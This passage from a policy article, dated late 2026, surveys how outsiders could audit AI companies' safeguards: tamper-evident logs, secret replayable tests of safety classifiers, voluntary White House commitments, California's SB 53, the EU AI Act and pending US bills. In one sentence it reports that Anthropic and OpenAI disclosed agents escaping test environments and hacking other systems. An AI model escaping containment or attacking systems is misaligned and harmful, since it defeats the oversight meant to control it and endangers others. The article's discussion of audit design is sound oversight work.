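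AI companies have adopted part of this. OpenAI's September guidelines call for unalterable records of agents' activity, and Anthropic keeps such a log of its reviewers' access to stored conversations. Neither has announced that an outsider holds the fingerprints, so outsiders still have to trust the company that the records are unchanged. Even a perfect log would prove only that nobody changed it later, and it could still have been incomplete when it was written.

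Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposes tests that outsiders can replay. For a classifier, such a test could work like this:

1. An auditor writes 200 harmful requests, keeps them secret, and deposits a fingerprint of the list with a regulator.
2. The auditor sends them to the live service from ordinary accounts and records how many the classifier blocks.
3. Months later, a second auditor checks the list against the fingerprint and sends the same requests again.

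If the classifier blocks 190 requests the first time and 186 the second, the difference could easily be chance. A fall to 176 would probably mean the classifier had become weaker. The requests need to stay secret because a developer that knew them could train its classifier on them. The provider would also have to permit harmful test requests in advance without learning which accounts will send them, because it could treat those accounts differently if it knew.

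Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. So far, replay has mostly been improvised, as when Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. No provider has announced a standing arrangement for outsiders to replay harmful requests.

### Promises, bills and laws

Auditors have so far had access to these companies because the companies allowed it, and the next deadlines are also voluntary. On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose four commitments had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since accepted. By December 31, each will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an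 external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The order is awkward because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit. Each company also sets its own standards, so one company's minimum may be lower than another's. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators, and OpenAI presents its pilots as fulfilling the accord, so the December deadline may change little at either company, though it could matter more at the other four.

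| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it could add to an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary | Internal records and some staff, on the company's terms |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An external auditor at each of six companies, with no set end date |
| SB 53 (California) | Law | Published claims to check, and incident reports to the state |
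| EU AI Act | Law, enforceable against providers of general-purpose models since August 2 | Evaluations by the European Commission, with fines |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Before the court | Possibly internal records and testimony |
| Three bills in Congress | Not law | A federal regulator that can order evaluations and block models |

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes the idea behind California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. The report advises California to strengthen the organisations that do evaluations and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. It also identifies the level of detail in companies' frameworks as an important early choice. This matters for safeguards because an auditor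 can test "the classifier screens every request from outside the company" but can do little with "we use appropriate safeguards".

Incident reports are a weaker check on coverage, because a company can't report a gap it hasn't noticed. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Independence is an issue even for the Carnegie report, because one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

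The European Commission has the strongest powers now in force. According to The Next Web in August, it can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that wants to sell in Europe can't refuse an evaluation by the Commission, as it could one by METR or Transluce. Bloomberg reported on December 4, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could examine the classifiers on a released model but perhaps not the monitoring of those tests.

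The bills in Congress would give American officials similar powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from December, describes three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argued in August that it would create a market for independent verification, much as financial audits became an expected sign of credibility.
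- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to reduce reviewers' dependence on the companies, because the evaluators would work for the government. It wouldn't by itself solve the shortage of people who can do these evaluations.

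California sued OpenAI on November 16, the day the company announced its embedded assessors. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The allegation is unproven, but if the case gets far enough, the state could demand internal messages and question staff under oath, including those who handled the June 27 alert.
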